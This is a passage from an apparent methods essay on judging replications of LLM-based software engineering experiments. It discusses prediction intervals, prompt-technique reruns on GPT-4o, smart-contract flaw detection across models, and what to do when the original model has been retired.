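Destefanis, Shepperd and Yousefi (2026), in *The Replication Assessment Problem in Software Engineering*, reviewed ten replications from 2021 to 2025 and found that only six clearly stated the basis for their verdict. One reported success without giving any criterion. The sample is small, and a single researcher coded it. Destefanis and colleagues propose setting the criteria before seeing the results, judging whether the effects are compatible and not just whether both are significant, not treating pooled data as a verdict, and reporting inconclusive outcomes as inconclusive.

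Suppose the planning team ran each version six times and found a gain of 3.0 points, and a replication of the same size found a gain of 1.2. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, each estimated gain has a standard error of 0.87. The replication's 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 2.9. The interval includes zero, so a replicator who looks only for significance would report a failure. It also excludes 3.0, which seems to confirm the failure.

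Both readings leave out the uncertainty in the original estimate. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.87 × √2, or about 1.22 points. If both studies measured the same true gain, the replication should fall within 3.0 ± 2.4 points, or 0.6 to 5.4, about 95% of the time. This range is called a prediction interval, and 1.2 lies inside it. The two results are compatible, so the laboratory can reasonably pool them, which gives a gain of 2.1 points (0.9 to 3.3). Planning probably helps, but probably by less than the 3 points that would justify its cost.

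None of the ten replications used a prediction interval. If the original study was small, however, the interval is so wide that almost any result is compatible with it. The laboratory should therefore also name a margin in advance and call the outcome inconclusive if the data can't show whether the difference lies within that margin.

The laboratory also has to decide whether the number, the direction or the ranking must hold. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, partly replicated a comparison of prompts for writing Python functions. On the same 195 tasks, GPT-4o passed less often than in the original study with all three prompts that the studies shared:

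| Prompt | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 47.7% | 42.3% |
| Task with two worked examples | 51.6% | 43.6% |
| Task with a request to reason step by step | 47.2% | 41.0% |

How far this replication succeeded depends on the criterion. The scores fell by 6.5 points on average, but the ranking stayed the same, with worked examples first and step-by-step reasoning last. The gain from worked examples was still positive but shrank from 3.9 points to 1.3.

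A ranking is a poor way to judge a replication when the scores are close. In the study that Lalonde and colleagues repeated, the basic prompt tied for first among seven variants at 52.6%. In the replication it scored 49.5% and came fifth. The published percentages fit a set of 95 tasks, so the basic prompt probably solved three fewer tasks. The original study concluded only that elaborate prompts bring modest gains, and that conclusion still held.

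### A procedure for when the model is gone

The best remedy is to replicate a study before its model is retired. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (Iuliano, De Vito and Di Nucci, 2026) reran a study of how well GPT-4 finds flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. It used the original model snapshot while that was still available, with the same 142 contracts, prompts and settings, over five runs. On average, the model found 90% of the real flaws, compared with 88% in the original study, and 24% of its alarms were correct, compared with 23%. Lalonde and colleagues likewise ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its retirement and measured an average repair rate of 60.2%, compared with 60.8% in the original study. These close matches suggest that results can reproduce well when the model, prompts and tasks are the same.

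Once the provider has retired the model, a replicator can still learn a good deal by working in this order:

1. Write down which claim is under test and whether its number, direction or ranking has to hold.
2. Repeat the original analysis on the archived outputs.
3. Run a model that is still available on the original materials, with every arm of the experiment.
4. Add a current model.

With the original model no longer available, the direction of the effect is usually a fairer test than the published number, because another model will almost certainly score differently. For the planning experiment, the laboratory might require a gain above zero on both replacement models and call the outcome inconclusive if the interval for either includes zero.

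Gómez and colleagues don't count reanalyzing old data as replication, since nobody runs the experiment again. Reanalysis is still worth doing first because it distinguishes scoring errors from changes in the model. If the translations from the original translation study had been archived, the replicators could have run the tests on them. A score near 80% would have ruled out the test environment and suggested that the model had changed. A score near 50% would have suggested a problem with the environment or the original scoring.

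The closest available match to the original model is usually another snapshot from the same family, or an open-weight model if the original study included one as a baseline. The laboratory has to run both the control and the planning version on it, and should change nothing else. Rudyk and colleagues capped each answer at 1,024 tokens and reached GPT-4o through OpenRouter. The cap, the use of OpenRouter or a different snapshot could have contributed to the 6.5-point fall, and their data can't be used to tell which did.

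Iuliano and colleagues also ran the smart-contract experiment on four open-weight models. In the original study, GPT-4 found most flaws but raised many false alarms.

| Model | Share of real flaws found | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, rerun | 90% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 18% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 75% | 23% |
| RWKV-7 | 30% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 29% | 15% |

Most alarms were false on every model that could be scored, as in the original study. GPT-4's thoroughness did not carry over to two of the models, which missed about 70% of the flaws. Two other models got stuck in loops and produced nothing to score. The models differ in size, training and design, so Iuliano and colleagues don't attribute the differences in results to any one of these. An engineer can still conclude that a tool built on one of the weaker models should not be expected to match GPT-4's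 thoroughness.

Repeating the study with a current model shows whether the finding still matters, but it can hide an effect if the tasks have become too easy. If the model solves 480 of the 500 tasks without a plan, planning can add at most 4 points, and a gain of zero would be weak evidence about harder tasks. In that case, the laboratory should also run both versions on harder tasks and report those results separately, because they belong to a new experiment.

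### Whether old studies are worth repeating

Some researchers regard experiments on particular models as snapshots of their time. They argue that by the time anyone reruns a study of GPT-3.5, developers have moved on to better models, and the money would be better spent on a new study.

In *What Survives the Next Model?*, Salsabil, Saha and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this view. They replaced each of 35 techniques from ICSE 2026 papers with a single prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than the technique had used. A separate LLM call wrote each prompt from the text of the technique's paper, and Sonnet had one attempt and no tools. The single prompt beat 13 of the techniques outright, had mixed results against nine, and lost to the other 13. It did best on code generation and worst where a technique supplied information that the model lacked, such as the results of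 a program analysis.

The comparison has limits. Salsabil and colleagues took the techniques' scores from the papers, and their budget of $15 per paper covered the full dataset for only 15 papers. More importantly, they compared a new model alone with an old model plus a technique. That is enough for a company choosing between those two options, but it doesn't show whether the technique would also improve the new model.

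Angermeir and colleagues reply that the snapshot view would be harmless if newer models were better at everything, because old results would then be a minimum. But several scores fell when they reran the translation and summarisation studies. Their reply is weaker than it sounds, because nobody knows which model versions produced the original scores, and the replacements were themselves old models. Still, the reruns show that a reader can't assume a published score is a minimum.

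The snapshot view is right about scores, since there is little reason to spend $500 confirming the pass rate of a model that no one uses. It is much weaker for comparisons, because researchers and companies keep using a technique after the model it was tested on is gone. Only reruns showed that the summarisation method had lost its lead for Python and PHP, and that the gain from worked examples had shrunk by two-thirds. Replication also exposes faults in the materials that later studies would inherit. Before running anything, Rudyk and colleagues found that three of the original 221 tasks had missing or incorrect examples.
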